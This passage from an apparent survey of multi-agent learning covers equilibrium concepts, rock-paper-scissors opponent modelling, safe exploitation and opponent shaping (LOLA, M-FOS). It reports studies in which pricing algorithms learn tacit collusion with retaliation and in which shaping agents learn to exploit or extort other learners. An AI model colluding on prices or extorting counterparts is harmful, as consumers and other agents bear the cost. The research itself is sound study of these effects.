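Hakim and colleagues then ask how likely play is to reach each sink from a given starting distribution. Their process moves along each arrow with probability proportional to the mover's gain. From (A, C), the column player can gain 1 by moving to A or 3 by moving to B, and the row player can gain 4 by moving to C. Play therefore enters the cycle with probability (1 + 3)/8 = 1/2. The probability is the same from the other three combinations that pay nothing. If all nine starting points are equally likely, the players end up in the cycle with probability (4 + 4 × 1/2)/9 = 2/3, although both would earn more at (C, C).

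Hakim and colleagues proved that one can compute these probabilities efficiently when play starts from pure actions. They used simulation for mixed starting points. Finding the sinks takes little longer than reading the payoff table.

The predictions depend on details of the process. If every improving move were equally likely whatever its size, the probability of ending in the cycle would rise from 0.67 to 0.74. α-Rank, which Shayegan Omidshafiei and colleagues proposed in 2019 for ranking trained agents, gives a very different prediction. It models a population for each player, in which a rare mutant tries a new strategy and either takes over or dies out. A parameter α controls how strongly payoffs affect the outcome. α-Rank then ranks combinations of strategies by the share of time the populations spend at each in the long run.

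In α-Rank even a harmful mutation occasionally takes over, so play can escape from a sink. Some player has to accept a loss of 1 to leave the cycle and a loss of 4 to leave (C, C). As α grows, escapes from (C, C) become far rarer than escapes from the cycle, so the populations spend nearly all their time at (C, C). Play cannot escape from a sink in Hakim and colleagues' model, because its noise never reintroduces an abandoned action. A modeller has to decide which of these assumptions fits the system, and cannot do so from the game's payoffs. Garrido-Merchán adds that nobody understands how an α-Rank score relates to the payoffs of a deployed system.

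### Games with changing states

In stochastic games, the usual counterpart of Nash equilibrium is a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which each player's policy depends only on the state and is a best response from every state. Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang proved that even the weaker coarse correlated version is PPAD-hard to approximate if the policy has to stay the same over time. This holds even when there are only two players and they take turns.

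Regret is also harder to define, because what a different policy would have earned depends on which states it would have led to and how the other learners would have reacted. The record of play doesn't contain that information.

*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, first posted August 2026) proposes the Markov Bayes coarse correlated equilibrium, which avoids this comparison. A mediator draws a policy for each player, then draws a state according to how often those policies visit it. The players see the state but not the policies. Each can follow the mediator's recommendation, which comes from the drawn policies, or choose a fixed action for that turn. Afterwards everyone follows the drawn policies. The mediator's distribution is an equilibrium if, in every state that occurs, no fixed action does better on average than following the recommendation. With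 only one state, this reduces to ordinary coarse correlated equilibrium.

Their example is a two-player investment game. Each player earns 1 per round in the good state and 0 in the bad state, and investing costs 0.5. In the bad state, the probability of moving to the good state next round is the number of players who invest divided by three. Investing has no effect in the good state, which lasts another round with probability 3/4. With a discount factor of 0.8, investing in the bad state is worthwhile if the other player invests there less than half the time. In a Markov perfect equilibrium, therefore, either one player always invests in the bad state and the other never does, or both invest there half the time. The stationary coarse correlated version of this equilibrium allows no other investment rates.

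The new concept allows many more. Suppose that in the bad state the players are equally likely to be in either of two phases. In one, the first player invests 2/3 of the time and the second never invests. In the other, the roles are reversed. Averaged over both phases, each player invests a third of the time. Each extra investment by the first player gains about 0.115 in the first phase and loses about 0.038 in the second. If the first player switched to always investing, it would add 1/3 of an investment per turn in the first phase and a full one in the second, so the gain and loss would cancel out. One might expect this pattern from two learners whose policies keep shifting.

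D'Andrea and Light proved that two ordinary kinds of reinforcement learning approach this set: an actor-critic method, which learns the values of actions while adjusting its policy, and a policy-gradient method that learns from complete episodes. A learner only needs to have no regret at each state and accurately estimate the value of the current policies. They also proved the converse, that every equilibrium in the set is reached by some algorithm meeting both requirements, so no smaller set would cover every case.

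The test of rationality is weak because it doesn't check whether a player would gain by changing their whole policy. The proofs also cover learners that keep a separate entry for every state, but not the neural networks that most current systems use.

### Pricing algorithms

Markets are the most closely studied setting in which simple learners settle away from the one-shot equilibrium. In 2020 Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari, Vincenzo Denicolò and Sergio Pastorello published simulations in which two Q-learning programs set prices for competing products. Each program chose one of 15 prices based on both prices from the previous period, and tried random prices less and less often. With a unit cost of 1, the one-shot equilibrium price was about 1.47, while a monopolist selling both products would have charged about 1.93.

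The programs never communicated, but their prices settled well above the equilibrium level. Their extra profit was typically 70% to 90% of the difference between the equilibrium profit and the monopoly profit. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and over the next few periods both prices climbed back to about where they had been.

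This looks like collusion supported by punishment, as in the folk theorem. If so, the behavior departs from the stage-game equilibrium but is still consistent with a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. In many of the runs, the final strategies were best responses to each other in that repeated game.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes doubted that punishment was the main cause of high prices. They studied programs that gave no weight to future profits, so the prospect of retaliation could not influence their prices. Prices could still end up near the monopoly level if the programs learned only about the prices they had charged. When the programs also calculated what other prices would have earned, they reached competitive prices. On this account, high prices can persist because a program tried a lower price at a bad moment, recorded a poor result and never corrected it. This resembles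 a self-confirming equilibrium, in which players are wrong only about things they never observe.

Arnoud den Boer, Janusz Meylahn and Maarten Pieter Schinkel examined how the original algorithm works and saw no immediate reason for alarm. The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, far longer than most firms could experiment with real prices. In later work, Calvano and colleagues distinguished genuine collusion from "spurious" collusion, in which the programs have merely failed to learn to compete. High prices alone could come from either kind, but the retaliation in their experiments is evidence of genuine collusion.

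German petrol stations provide evidence from a real market. Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu had no direct record of which stations used pricing software, so they inferred its use from sudden changes in how stations set prices. Where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had apparently adopted the software, and the rise began about a year later. The delay suggests that the programs, or the people who ran them, gradually learned to avoid competing on price. The data do not show whether they did so by punishing price cuts, so we cannot tell whether the stations had reached an equilibrium of the repeated game.

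## Does an agent do better by modelling its opponents?

An agent that plays against strangers cannot control how they learn, but its designer can ask which opponents it is likely to meet and how much it will earn against them, as Shoham and colleagues recommended. The obvious approach is opponent modelling, in which the agent predicts an opponent's actions from evidence about its behaviour and responds to the prediction. This can earn much more than an equilibrium strategy, but the agent can lose heavily when its prediction is wrong. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough that we can calculate both the gain and the risk.

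### Rock-paper-scissors tournaments

The table gives the row player's payoffs. The column player gets the same amounts with the sign reversed.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

In the only equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time. A player who does this breaks even on average against everybody, including someone who always plays rock. In *RoShamBo Programming Competition*, Billings (1999) told entrants that he would not accept a program that played at random, and that they shouldn't want to enter one anyway, because it could not exploit the weaker programs and so was sure to finish in the middle of the table.

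In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) had 43 programs from Billings's contests play 1,000-round matches. Greenberg, which won the second contest, beat its opponents by an average of 288 points per match. A random program averaged 0, and one that always played rock lost by 610. Luck cannot explain Greenberg's result, because a random player's total over 1,000 rounds typically varies by only about 26 points. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of the contest site RPSContest, random programs there win about half their matches, and the best programs win 80% to 90%.

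Shoham and colleagues also cited a tournament for people, held in Toronto in 2005, whose winner claimed to have read his opponents' minds. This is weaker evidence, because the matches lasted only a few throws and, with 495 entrants, somebody would have won even if they had all chosen at random. An equilibrium player would have had about the same chance of winning as anyone else.

As Fudenberg and Levine replied, a winner need not play an equilibrium strategy even if the population as a whole is in equilibrium. A population is in equilibrium when no strategy does better on average against a randomly drawn opponent than the strategies already in use. Suppose a third of the entrants always play rock, a third always play paper and a third always play scissors. If each match is a single throw, nobody can expect to gain by switching, although each entrant is completely predictable.

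In a 1,000-round match, however, an observant player can identify such an opponent after one round and win the other 999. The contest programs fail Fudenberg and Levine's test, because a program that always plays rock could gain about 900 points per match by switching to Greenberg's method. Part of that gap comes from how Billings set up the contests, since he supplied 18 of the 43 programs himself and some of those were weak on purpose.

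### The price of a prediction

Suppose you expect an opponent to play rock 50% of the time, and paper and scissors 25% each. Paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, so it earns 0.25 a round. Rock earns 0, and scissors loses 0.25.

A cautious player might choose paper with probability w and otherwise play the equilibrium strategy. Each round, this earns 0.25w if the prediction is right but loses w if the opponent always plays scissors. With w = 0.2, the player expects to gain 50 points over 1,000 rounds and risks losing 200. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) uses matching pennies to illustrate the same kind of mixture.

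The player can gain more for the same risk by taking all of paper's extra weight from scissors. The probabilities are then 1/3 for rock, 1/3 + w for paper and 1/3 − w for scissors. On average, this strategy earns 0.5w against the predicted opponent and still loses at most w against any opponent. With w = 0.2, the expected gain rises to 100 points.

### Counting actions and guessing types

Fictitious play uses the simplest model, a count of the opponent's past actions. After seeing rock, scissors, paper, rock and paper, the agent predicts 40% rock, 40% paper and 20% scissors, and plays paper. Fudenberg and Levine note that, for a suitable prior, this is rational Bayesian learning by an agent convinced that the opponent draws every action from the same unknown distribution. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) applies a similar idea to games with hidden information,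 such as poker. The agent averages the strategies the opponent might have, weighting each by its probability given the evidence, and plays a best response to the average.

Counting fails if the opponent's actions depend on the past. An opponent that rotates through rock, paper and scissors plays each a third of the time, so the counts suggest that it is random. The agent could instead keep separate counts for each recent history, but there are about 3.5 billion possible histories of ten rounds. Longer histories can also make the agent more predictable. Lanctot and colleagues tried this with no-regret learners:

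| Rounds of history used | Average gain per match | Worst loss to any of the 43 programs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48 to 67 | 22 to 35 |
| 1 | 165 to 178 | 48 to 91 |
| 2 | 171 to 175 | 100 to 155 |

Using the last round produced a large gain. Also using the round before it added almost nothing to that gain and made the learners much easier to beat.

Counts also adjust slowly when an opponent changes strategy. *Multiagent Learning* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) gives the example of a player that counts only the last five actions. It adjusts quickly, but an estimate from five rounds has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, almost as large as the difference between 50% and 25%.

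An agent can learn faster if it starts with a list of possible opponents. In the type-based method that Albrecht and Stone describe, each type is a rule that gives the probability of every action after any history. The agent begins with a probability for each type and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(type | history) ∝ P(history | type) × P(type).

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to be random or to be the rock-heavy player above, and it plays rock, rock, paper, rock. The probability of this sequence is (1/3)⁴ ≈ 0.012 for the random type and 0.5³ × 0.25 ≈ 0.031 for the rock-heavy type. The probability that the opponent is rock-heavy therefore rises from 50% to 72% in four rounds.

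The method can fail badly if the real opponent is not on the list. An agent that considers only these two types will always play paper, since paper earns 0.25 against the rock-heavy player and 0 against the random one. If the opponent in fact always plays scissors, the agent loses every round and becomes more and more certain that the opponent is random, because a random player plays scissors more often than the rock-heavy one does. It keeps playing paper because it still expects paper to do at least as well as any other move. Adding more types makes this failure less likely, and Albrecht and Stone suggest drawing them from past encounters or learning new ones during play.

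Planning is also difficult in longer games. An ideal agent would consider how each action might help it identify the opponent, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. A common shortcut is to draw an opponent type at random according to the agent's current beliefs, simulate the game against that type, and repeat many times. Albrecht and Stone point out that this shortcut leaves out the value of information, because beliefs do not change within a simulation.

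### Second-guessing

The opponent may be modelling the agent too. The standard formal treatment is Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi's interactive POMDP, from 2005. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which an agent cannot see the full state of the world.) The agent has beliefs about the state of the world and about the other agent's beliefs, which may include beliefs about the first agent. The modeller sets a maximum depth to prevent an infinite regress, and the agent at the lowest level does not model anyone. The calculation quickly becomes unmanageable, since ten possible models at each of three levels already give 1,000 combinations.

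Rock-paper-scissors allows a version that needs much less computation. If you expect rock, you play paper. If the opponent foresees this, they play scissors, so you play rock. If they foresee that too, they play paper, so you play scissors. One more step leads back to paper, so there are only three responses to any prediction.

Iocaine Powder, the program that won the first contest, used this. According to Lanctot and colleagues, it kept several predictors, based on action frequencies and on matching recent play with earlier stretches of the match. It built six strategies from each predictor by second-guessing and triple-guessing, and played whichever strategy would have done best so far. *Playing Iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors with an Evolutionary Algorithm* adds that this lets the program find out how many steps ahead the opponent is thinking instead of assuming a depth. Because the program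 relies on past success, it can still choose badly if the opponent changes depth at the right moment. Iocaine Powder came third in the second contest, according to the ICGA, an association for research on computer games. The winner, Greenberg, extended Iocaine Powder's method with more predictors.

### Neural networks and language models

A neural network can learn what to look for in an opponent's history, so the designer does not have to list the types of opponent. Lanctot and colleagues trained a separate network for each contest program to predict that program's next action from the last 20 rounds. For the programs that people had entered in the contest, accuracy ranged from 48% to 94%, compared with 33% for guessing.

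They then trained a single network on 30 of the programs. It predicted those programs correctly 69% of the time, but only 56% of the time in games among the 13 it had never seen, so the programs evidently share some patterns, but not all. They also trained a reinforcement learning agent to beat the programs. It won about 220 points per match against the whole collection, but when they left ten programs out of its training, it won only 120 to 130 against those ten.

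Agents of the same kind that trained against each other did much worse, gaining 16 points at best. R-NaD, an algorithm designed to approach a Nash equilibrium, finished near zero. Lanctot and colleagues got the best results by training an agent partly against the 43 programs and partly against another copy of itself, while also having it learn to identify its opponent. It won 258 points per match, and its worst loss to any of the programs was 11. Iocaine Powder won 255, and its worst loss was 5. Hand-written programs from around 2000 still had the best two scores when Lanctot and colleagues subtracted each agent's worst loss from its average gain.

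Lanctot and colleagues also tried Chinchilla, a 2022 language model far weaker than current ones. They gave it a description of the task and the history of the match as text, and had it predict the opponent's next action. Ordinary code then played the action that would beat the prediction. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, won 201 points per match without training on the game. Only three of the 43 programs had better overall scores. The smallest version, with 400 million parameters, did very badly, so the ability to learn an opponent's habits from context grew with model size.

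In this setup the model did not have to act on its own predictions, a step that can be a weak point. In experiments published in 2025, Elif Akata and co-workers had GPT-4, a model from 2023, play the battle of the sexes repeatedly with a partner that alternated between the two events. GPT-4 failed to adapt to this pattern, but it did better when the researchers told it to predict the partner's next choice before making its own.

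### Three requirements for a learner

A learner that models opponents needs some protection against those it cannot model, and it should also do reasonably well against copies of itself. Powers and Shoham turned these aims into three requirements. After enough rounds, and with high probability, a learner's average payoff should be within a small ε of these levels:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any opponent in a chosen target set, the payoff of a best response to that opponent.
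- **Compatibility:** in self-play, the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the stage game, ignoring equilibria that another equilibrium improves on for one player without hurting the other.
- **Safety:** against any opponent at all, the security level.

The number of rounds that counts as "enough" may grow only polynomially as ε shrinks, which rules out guarantees that take impractically long to achieve. In the battle of the sexes, compatibility requires a payoff of at least 1 per round, because both players prefer either pure equilibrium to the mixed one.

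Powers and Shoham's own algorithm takes stationary opponents as its target set. It begins with a strategy called BullyMixed, which is the mixed strategy that earns most if the opponent best-responds to it. In Chicken, for example, this means daring and waiting for the opponent to yield. If BullyMixed earns less than it should, the algorithm sometimes switches to a best response during a second trial period. It then chooses how to continue:

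1. If the opponent's action frequencies have stayed about the same, it assumes the opponent is stationary and best-responds to the whole history.
2. Otherwise, if BullyMixed has been earning what it should, it keeps playing BullyMixed.
3. If neither is true, it best-responds to the opponent's recent play.

Whenever the agent's average payoff falls too far below the security level, it plays the maximin strategy for a while. Powers and Shoham state that the agent meets all three requirements in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε takes eight times as many rounds.

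They tested it in a tournament of 11 algorithms on games from GAMUT, a program that generates many kinds of games. Each pair played 200,000 rounds, and only the last 20,000 counted. Against every opponent except itself, the new algorithm scored at least as well as any other algorithm did. BullyMixed scored higher against it, because the new algorithm yields to a bullying strategy and accepts the worse outcome in games like Chicken. When each algorithm played a copy of itself, the new one came a close second to Hyper-Q, and the bullying strategies were near the bottom.

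These are good results, but they leave out the first 180,000 rounds, when a learner's mistakes reduce its rewards. The ranking also depends on which algorithms are playing. Albrecht and Stone report a 2012 study that found no clear winner among five other algorithms playing in mixed groups. The five included Nash-Q, a version of regret matching and two algorithms that model opponents. They played all 78 structurally different two-by-two games in which players rank the four outcomes without ties, and 500 random three-player games.

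The requirements have gaps too. In *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) consider compatibility too weak in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where it requires only the payoff of mutual defection. Powers and Shoham had criticised Bowling and Veloso's criteria over the same outcome. A target set of stationary opponents is also narrow. A learner that takes tit-for-tat for a stationary player will defect and earn 1 a round, although cooperation would earn 3. DiGiovanni and Zell describe later algorithms, CMLeS and Manipulator, that handle opponents who react to a limited number of past rounds. CMLeS treats those rounds as the state of a single-agent learning problem, so it can learn that cooperation earns more.

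No learner can meet the first requirement for every target set. Suppose the set contains a player who always cooperates and one who uses grim trigger. They behave identically until the learner defects, so the learner must decide whether to defect without knowing which one it faces. In Powers and Shoham's Prisoner's Dilemma, a learner that never defects gets 3 a round against the cooperator when it could get 4. A learner that defects against grim trigger gets at most 1 in each later round, instead of 3.

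### Exploiting an opponent safely

Safety in Powers and Shoham's sense is only a fallback. In zero-sum games, researchers have looked for strategies that use a model to exploit the opponent while limiting losses if the model is wrong. A strategy's exploitability is how much it can lose, relative to equilibrium, against an opponent that best-responds to it. In 2004, Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling proposed that an agent consider only strategies with an exploitability of at most ε and choose the one that does best against its model. The rock-paper-scissors strategy that moves probability from scissors to paper is an example.

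In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) found a way to do this in a large game. Their restricted Nash response is an equilibrium strategy for a modified game, in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise do anything. When p is 0 the result is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and when p is 1 it is a best response to the model. They proved that for any p above 0, no strategy that is equally or less exploitable does better against the model.

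For the rock-heavy opponent, the restricted Nash response is the uniform strategy when p is below 2/3. At p = 0.75, it plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, which earns 1/6 a round if the model is right and loses at most 1/3. When p is above 8/9, it always plays paper.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas Hold'em, using seven existing poker programs as opponents. They typically observed about five million hands to build each model. For each model, they then computed a best response and a restricted Nash response. They chose p so that the restricted Nash response had an exploitability of about 100 in a simplified version of the game. Exploitability is measured in thousandths of a small bet per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750.

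| Opponent | Near-equilibrium program | Best response to the model | Restricted Nash response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | 234 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | 111 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | 112 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

Best responses did badly against opponents they weren't designed to beat. The one designed for A60 lost 701 a hand to A80. Averaged over all opponents, including the near-equilibrium program, the seven best responses scored between −148 and 3, while the restricted Nash responses scored between 43 and 78. The near-equilibrium program averaged 56, so a restricted Nash response aimed at the wrong opponent has little or no advantage over equilibrium play.

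An agent still has to work out which opponent it is facing. Johanson and colleagues had a program choose among four of these counter-strategies during matches of 1,000 hands, based on how well each was doing. Against two opponents that none of the four was designed for, the program did better than the near-equilibrium program when it chose among restricted Nash responses, but worse when it chose among best responses.

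These methods accept some risk from the start. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, showed that an agent can sometimes exploit an opponent without ever expecting less than the value of the game. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, explain that an opponent gives the agent a "gift" by playing a strategy that loses something against an equilibrium strategy. The agent keeps a running total of these gifts and plays a best response to its model only when the exploitability of that response is no more than the total. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium strategy. The total counts what the agent's strategy earned in expectation, so it excludes gains from luck.

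Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because the equilibrium strategy breaks even against every strategy, so an agent must take some risk to exploit even an opponent who always plays rock. This changes if the game has a fourth action, forfeit, which always loses 1. If the opponent forfeits once while the agent is playing the equilibrium strategy, the agent is 1 ahead and can safely play paper for a round. Even if the opponent plays scissors, the agent only drops back to zero, the value of the game.

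Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure the running total from the worst result the agent's starting strategy could produce. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) relaxes the standard because the agent's starting strategy may already be exploitable.

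An agent can also adjust its caution to the evidence. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* describes an agent that keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one. As observations accumulate, the agent can exploit the opponent more, while its expected payoff stays above the security level with high probability. The paper reports tests on rock-paper-scissors and on a robot that plays table tennis with people.

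### Working with strangers

Teammates have no incentive to exploit an agent's wrong predictions, but the agent may have very little time to learn. In 2010 Stone and co-workers used the name ad hoc teamwork for the problem of cooperating with teammates an agent has never met, without an agreed protocol or a shared language. From 2013 to 2015, the RoboCup robot soccer competitions included drop-in games in which robots from different teams played on the same side.

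Suppose two robots must pass on the same side, left or right, and each earns 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Matching on either side is an equilibrium, so knowing the equilibria is little help in choosing a side. The security strategy is to toss a coin, which earns an average of 1/2 a round. Now suppose one robot knows that its teammate favours one side 90% of the time, but not which side. After seeing the teammate go left twice, it can be almost 99% sure that the teammate favours the left. It can then earn an average of about 0.9 a round by going left too.

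Albrecht and Stone point out that many reinforcement learning methods need thousands of rounds even in simple games, and that methods built for self-play assume control over all the agents. They recommend the type-based method instead. In one example, four predators chase a prey across a grid, and the agent controls one of them. It starts with four possible types for the other predators and plans by simulation. In a soccer example, four attackers face five defenders. The agent has learned a separate policy for playing with each of seven kinds of team, so during a game it only has to recognise which kind it has joined.

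The list of types is again the weak point. Researchers also tested the predator with student-written teammates that were not on its list. When the match is bad, the team misses a catch or a goal. The agent cannot protect itself by using a security strategy, because in the passing game that strategy would give up almost half of what the team could earn.

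## What happens when an agent anticipates that others are learning?

If an opponent is learning, an agent's actions now affect what the opponent will do later, and the agent can choose them with that in mind. Shoham and colleagues illustrated this with a small game:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

The row player gets 1 more from Down than from Up, whichever column the other player chooses. A column player who expects Down chooses Left, so the stage game's only equilibrium gives the row player 2 and the column player 1. But if the row player keeps playing Up, a column player who notices will switch to Right, and the row player will then get 3 and the column player 2.

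Suppose the column player uses fictitious play and has seen 100 rounds of Down. Right becomes the better reply once Up makes up more than a third of all rounds played, which takes 51 rounds of Up. The row player gives up a payoff of 1 in each of those rounds and earns it back over the next 51. A row player who always best-responds would never try this, because a best response takes the column player's action as given, even though that action here depends on the row player's past play.

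Stone pointed out that teaching works only if the other player learns. A row player who kept trying to teach someone who always chooses Left would lose 1 a round forever. Two teachers can also do badly against each other, as Stone had found in earlier work with Michael Littman on "bullies" in Chicken. Suppose a player gets 4 for daring while the other yields, 1 for yielding to a player who dares, and 0 if both dare. A bully keeps daring until the opponent yields, so against a learner it ends up earning 4 a round. Two bullies earn 0 each, although either could get 1 by yielding.

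### Why no-regret learners do not teach

Regret holds the opponent's past moves fixed, so it leaves out anything a learner could gain by teaching the opponent. In the game above, each round of Up adds 1 to the row player's regret for not having played Down. If average regret shrinks to zero, so does the share of rounds in which the row player plays Up.

Cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma adds regret in the same way, so a no-regret learner must almost stop cooperating, even against tit-for-tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it ends up receiving about 1 per round against tit-for-tat, although it would have received 3 by always cooperating. Regret matching has the same limitation.

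### Exploiting a no-regret learner

Other players can teach a no-regret learner, even though it doesn't teach them. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can earn by teaching such a learner. They compared these earnings with the leader's payoff, or Stackelberg value, which is the most a player could get by announcing a mixed strategy and letting the other player best-respond to it. In the game above, the row player would announce Up with a probability just over 1/3, so that the column player prefers Right, and would earn nearly 3.67.

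Deng and colleagues proved that a player can get as close as they like to the leader's payoff against any no-regret learner in the long run, provided none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. Suppose the row player chooses Up 40% of the time and the column player is the learner. Right then earns the learner 0.8 and Left earns 0.6, so each choice of Left adds 0.2 to its expected regret. A learner with a total regret of 100 after 10,000 rounds has chosen Left at most 500 times. The row player therefore averages at least 3.5 and the learner at most 0.8, which is less than the 1 it would get in equilibrium.

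A player cannot do better than the leader's payoff in the long run if the game is constant-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has no swap regret. Swap regret is similar to internal regret, but it allows the learner to replace several actions at once. Many common no-regret rules, including multiplicative weights, lack this protection. They are mean-based, so they nearly always choose an action with one of the highest past totals. A version of Deng and colleagues' example shows how to exploit them:

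| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's payoff is 0. The row player gains only at (Bottom, Right), and if Bottom is more likely than Top, the column player prefers Middle. But suppose the row player plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total so far:

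1. During the first 500 rounds the learner picks Left. By the end, the totals are 50 for Left, 0 for Right and −500 for Middle.
2. Bottom then reduces Left's total by 1 a round, so after about 50 rounds the learner switches to Right.
3. The learner stays with Right for the remaining 450 rounds, because Middle's total only gets back to 0 at the very end.

The row player earns 2 in each of those 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 over the whole game. The learner has no ordinary regret, since its total is 0 and no fixed action would have earned more. But Middle would have earned 1 in every round where the learner chose Right, so the learner's swap regret is 450.

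Later work found limits to this kind of exploitation. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example where a player facing two no-regret learners gets less than the leader's payoff. The player can still guarantee a weaker version of that payoff, in which the learners respond with a correlated equilibrium. A player may also have to discover the leader's strategy by experiment. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game where the number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the number of actions if the learner has no swap regret, but exponentially if the learner is mean-based, the kind that is easier to exploit beyond the leader's payoff.

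Deng and colleagues described how best to exploit a mean-based learner as a problem of steering the learner's running totals. They left open whether anyone could compute the solution. In 2025 Angelos Assos, Yuval Dagan and Nived Rajaraman proved that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find a near-optimal strategy against multiplicative weights.

### LOLA

AI researchers studied this problem with agents that learn by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting their policies in the direction that most increases their own payoff. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017) introduced LOLA, the best-known early method. LOLA is an example of opponent shaping, which means choosing actions to influence what another learner will do later.

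An ordinary "naive" learner treats the opponent's policy as fixed. A LOLA agent assumes that the opponent is about to take one naive learning step, and takes into account how its own policy affects that step. Agent 1's update is

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂,

where θ₁ is the list of numbers that define agent 1's policy, V₁ and V₂ are the two agents' expected payoffs, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change with respect to each agent's numbers. Agent 1's step size is δ, and η is the opponent's. The first new term is the naive update. The second multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on the opponent's next step by the value of that step to agent 1.

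In the teaching game, let x be the probability of Up and y the probability of Right. The expected payoffs are

V₁ = 2 + 2y − x and V₂ = 1 − x − y + 3xy.

A naive row player considers only that raising x lowers its own payoff at a rate of 1, so it moves towards Down. The column player's learning step is η(3x − 1), so raising x increases that step at a rate of 3η, and each unit of y is worth 2 to the row player. The LOLA update is therefore δ(6η − 1), and the row player moves towards Up if η is more than 1/6.

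Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores −1 a round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Each policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 and pairs of LOLA agents −1.06. The LOLA agents mostly learned to play tit-for-tat. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents reached the Nash equilibrium in almost every run, while naive learners never settled there.

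They also compared what each learner earned against different opponents in the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Learner | Against a naive learner | Against LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 | −1.17 |

Second-order LOLA assumes that its opponent is using LOLA. In this table, LOLA is the best choice against either opponent, so two LOLA agents are in equilibrium if these are the only learning rules available. Foerster and colleagues did not test LOLA against opponents that search more widely for ways to exploit it.

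In a larger test, the Coin Game, two agents move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gets 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour, which adds nothing to their combined score on average. LOLA agents took their own colour about 80% of the time, for a combined gain of about 0.6 points per coin. When they had to estimate the opponent's policy from its behaviour, they took their own colour only about 60% of the time, and the gain fell to about 0.2.

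LOLA also requires an agent to know its opponent's payoffs and to assume that the opponent follows a particular learning rule. That assumption is false when LOLA agents play each other, because each tries to shape the other while assuming that the other is not doing the same. Timon Willi and co-authors discuss this inconsistency in *COLA* (2022). Earlier work had shown that LOLA agents can move away from stable points where naive learners would stay, and researchers suspected that the false assumption was the cause.

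### Learning how to shape

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu et al., 2022) avoids calculating the opponent's learning step. Its method, M-FOS, treats a series of games as one long game in which each turn is a full game. In each turn, the agent chooses a policy, plays with it and receives the total reward, and then the opponent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning can find a good way to choose these policies, so the agent can plan many of the opponent's learning steps ahead.

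*Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) reports that M-FOS agents usually learn to exploit naive learners when they train against them, while two M-FOS agents that train against each other learn to reciprocate. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that M-FOS agents rediscovered zero-determinant extortion, a strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012.

One extortion strategy for the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 cooperates with these probabilities:

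| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the opponent defected | 1/2 |
| Only the extorter defected | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

Over a long game, the extorter's average payoff exceeds 1 by three times as much as the opponent's does, whatever the opponent does. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which gives the extorter an average of 3.73 and the opponent 1.91. A learner that follows its own payoff will accept this, since mutual defection would earn it only 1. But if two extorters with this fixed strategy meet, they will eventually both defect in the same round, and then they defect forever.

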